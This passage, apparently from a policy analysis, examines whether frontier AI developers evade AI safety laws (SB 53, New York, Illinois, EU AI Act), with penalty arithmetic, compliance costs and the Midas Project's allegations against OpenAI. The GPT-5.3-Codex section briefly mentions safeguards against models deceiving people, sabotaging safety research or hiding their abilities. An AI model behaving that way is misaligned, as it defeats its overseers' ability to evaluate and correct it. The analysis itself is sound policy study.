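Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to the future. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases in Europe, but that its researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

The risk may be small, because disclosure rules require little of companies and large markets are hard to leave. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, says SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). He was criticizing OpenAI, not dismissing arbitrage, but his point suggests that few companies would give up California's customers to avoid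 writing a plan whose contents they control. Heim and Koessler add a technical reason: a developer that cuts training compute generally gets a weaker model.

Industry groups and some think tanks worry more about duplicated compliance than about arbitrage. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that developers might face "a medley of compliance burdens". Reason Foundation prefers narrow disclosure rules like California's, but fears that five or ten more states will each write their own definitions. It cites a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason also worries that companies will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, burying useful information.

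These positions partly overlap. CCIA complained that both states' bills overlooked risky models from smaller developers, and Reason warned that a fixed compute threshold would miss efficient ones. A developer could exploit either gap. CCIA also said that New York's original bill would force many open-model projects to close or leave the state, which assumes that developers respond to rules by moving.

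### The maximum penalties

The table shows the maximum penalties for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, and how long it takes to earn that much.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 26 or 79 minutes |
| Illinois | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | 79 minutes |
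| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The EU figure for this company is 0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing an information request.

State penalties can add up, but SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. The law firm Steptoe gives failing to publish or update a framework as an example of one. If a developer skipped all four quarterly summaries of internal risks in a year, and each counted separately, it could owe California $4 million. In New York it could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, for a total of $10 million, which is still only 0.05% of $20 billion.

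The EU caps fines at 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of it, five times the maximum rate for a large company.

The EU's fine is a percentage of worldwide turnover, so it is also largest relative to European revenue for companies that sell little in Europe. For our $20 billion company, the maximum fine would equal 15% of a year's European revenue if Europe supplied 20% of its total revenue, and 60% if Europe supplied only 5%.

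General consumer law could cost companies more than SB 53. In its November suit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK. At that rate, 400 violations would total $1 million, but courts can count violations generously. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

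A developer cannot escape California's Unfair Competition Law by staying below SB 53's thresholds. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, seeks orders from a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and it does not depend on any compute or revenue test. The law can punish misleading claims, but it does not require anyone to publish a safety framework, so it does not replace the missing disclosures.

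### What it costs to comply and what it costs to leave

There seems to be no published estimate of what a frontier developer spends to comply with any of the four regimes. CCIA says mandatory audits would create inflexible costs, but gives no figure. We can instead ask how high compliance costs would have to be before each route paid off.

If a developer employed 20 people full-time on the disclosure rules at $400,000 a year each, it would spend $8 million a year. That is probably more than it costs to comply with the state laws, since the large labs tested their models and wrote safety reports before any law required them to.

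The version of Tarn that earns $2 billion a year in the United States would lose $420–520 million in revenue by blocking California, New York and Illinois. If a fifth of that were profit, Tarn would give up at least $84 million to save $8 million in compliance costs. Leaving would make sense only if compliance cost at least ten times as much.

Training a weaker model is no better for a large company. Losing just 1% of its sales to a rival with a slightly better model would cost the $20 billion company $200 million in revenue. On these figures, the law changes the decision only if the company was already within about $8 million of choosing the smaller model for its lower computing costs.

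For a small company, by contrast, compliance costs and the risk of a fine could cancel out the profit from operating in the EU. The earlier version of Tarn, with $300 million in total revenue, had $15 million a year in EU revenue. At the same profit margin, its EU profit would be $3 million. If it needed only five people to comply with the EU's rules, they would cost $2 million. A one-in-fifteen chance each year of the maximum fine would, on average, wipe out the remaining $1 million.

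These sums don't include the value of secrecy. When xAI sued over California's separate law on training data, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Yet LawAI points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the required summary must be and has no penalty of its own. xAI filed a federal lawsuit rather than settle for a vague summary, which suggests that a company may care much more about what a document reveals than about the cost of writing it. This concern should be smaller under SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but a candid risk assessment could still frighten customers or help someone suing the company.

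Cost is a sound reason to think the risk is overstated for large developers with many customers. It is a much weaker reason for small sellers in Europe, labs without customers, and any developer that can distil a model or reclassify an incident at almost no expense.

The complaint about duplication is much weaker now than when CCIA made it in October 2025. Most of the differences it listed between California and New York, including New York's larger fines and different definition of a catastrophe, disappeared when New York amended its law. A large developer will soon send quarterly summaries to three states instead of one, which adds eight filings a year. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spent two eight-hour days adapting each one, the extra filings would cost $128,000 a year.

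Reason's concern about ten different definitions is more serious, because differing definitions make compliance harder. But they also make it harder for a lab to avoid every law with one arrangement. For example, the three states' shared revenue test largely exempts a rich lab with no sales, but a spending test like the one in the Michigan bill would cover it.

### When thin or late compliance is cheaper

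A developer that finds a rule inconvenient can publish a vague document, which is usually lawful, or publish a required document late and risk a fine. It therefore may not need to restructure anything.

Suppose the $20 billion company has a model ready for release, but its risk assessment needs three more weeks. It expects the model to bring in $1 billion in its first year. If it can't recover the sales it loses by waiting, the delay costs:

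$1 billion × 3/52 ≈ $58 million

If California counts releasing the model without the assessment as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million. Even a certain fine of that size would be far cheaper than delaying the release. In the EU, a comparable breach could cost up to $600 million, so the company would expect to lose money by breaking the rule if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 10%.

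Besides a fine, a company accused of breaking a safety law may lose customers and staff, and a finding against it could help other plaintiffs. These consequences can deter violations, but they depend on someone noticing. A company that can safely ignore a rule also has little reason to restructure to avoid it lawfully.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was about compliance, not arbitrage. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as the company's first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

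Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own policy and therefore the law. It said the policy required safeguards to stop models rated High in cybersecurity from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the policy's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

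The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI had said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may always have intended its current reading of the policy, but it published the clarification only with the release that depended on it. SB 53's good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the policy meant and whether OpenAI's tests for autonomy were good enough.

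Officials have published no finding. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In late September, it served a subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Its November suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading rather than SB 53. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so a court may face a similar question under a different law.

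After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented this same safeguard, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

In September, the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which look easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

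OpenAI again said it was confident it complied, pointing to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether SB 53 required it to publish them.

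If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted as one, it would be $12 million (3 releases × 4 tiers × $1 million). Either amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The dispute complicates the view that the risk is overstated. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed passage before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex with almost no effort. If the Midas Project is right, the company failed to comply even though the law made compliance easy.

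Penalizing OpenAI could also discourage cautious ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without being certain, and the allegation depends on that rating. Another developer might decide it is safer to wait for definitive evidence before assigning a higher rating, since a lower one would bring fewer commitments under its own framework.

### Does missing evidence mean missing arbitrage?

The lack of evidence counts for more on some routes than on others. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one developer is deliberately using a particular route. If there is a chance d that the public would have found out by now, then hearing nothing lowers the 50% to:

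0.5 × (1 − d) / [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5]

A large developer that excluded the EU from a public launch to avoid the AI Act would probably attract attention. If the chance of discovery is 90%, a lack of reported cases lowers the estimated probability that this has happened from 50% to 9%. If a developer has quietly kept a training run below 10^26 operations, the chance of discovery may be only 10%, since even a large cluster could be missing from the available compute data. A lack of reports then lowers the estimate only from 50% to 47%. These starting figures are guesses, but with other reasonable ones, a lack of reports would still be stronger evidence against the first route than the second.

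Officials may not know much more than the public. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, even a subpoena may not reveal how a company classified its incidents.

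Some official evidence should arrive soon. Besides California's first summary of incident reports, the Attorney General will start publishing anonymized yearly reports based on whistleblower disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The whistleblower reports could be more useful for finding arbitrage, because an employee may know why a company cancelled a training run or moved a team. But an employee has less reason to report a lawful arrangement than a breach, so even these reports could miss arbitrage.

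Low stakes could also explain the absence of reported arbitrage. Developers have had little reason to avoid rules that cost them a few million dollars a year and carry small fines. That would support, for now, the view that the risk is overstated, but it would be weak evidence of how developers would behave under heavier duties.

### How audits and higher fines would change the incentives

Higher fines would discourage late or missing disclosures. In the three-week example, California would need a fine of at least $58 million to make waiting the cheaper choice, and more if the company thought it might not be caught. A maximum fine of 3% of revenue, as in the EU, would be enough for a $20 billion company.

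But a company that arranges to fall outside the law cannot be fined under it. Suppose California adopted the 3% maximum and kept its $500 million revenue test. A developer with $510 million in revenue could then be fined up to $15.3 million for a violation, compared with $1 million today, while one with $490 million would still face no fine. A developer that expected trouble complying would have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold. Higher fines could therefore lead some developers to arrange to fall outside the law instead of breaking it, unless legislators also closed the gaps in coverage.

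Audits would make thin compliance harder to hide. An auditor examining OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, could ask to see the risk tiers for each model, whether or not OpenAI had published them. But Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so audits could encourage developers to make vaguer promises unless the state also sets minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

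Audits are unlikely to drive large developers out of Illinois. The state has about 3.7% of the country's population, so the $2 billion version of Tarn would lose roughly $75 million a year in revenue by blocking access there. At a 20% profit margin, the audit would have to cost about $15 million a year before leaving paid off, and the main duties might still apply after Tarn left. Even a cheap audit would give a lab with no customers a reason to stay below the revenue threshold, since it would have no sales to lose.
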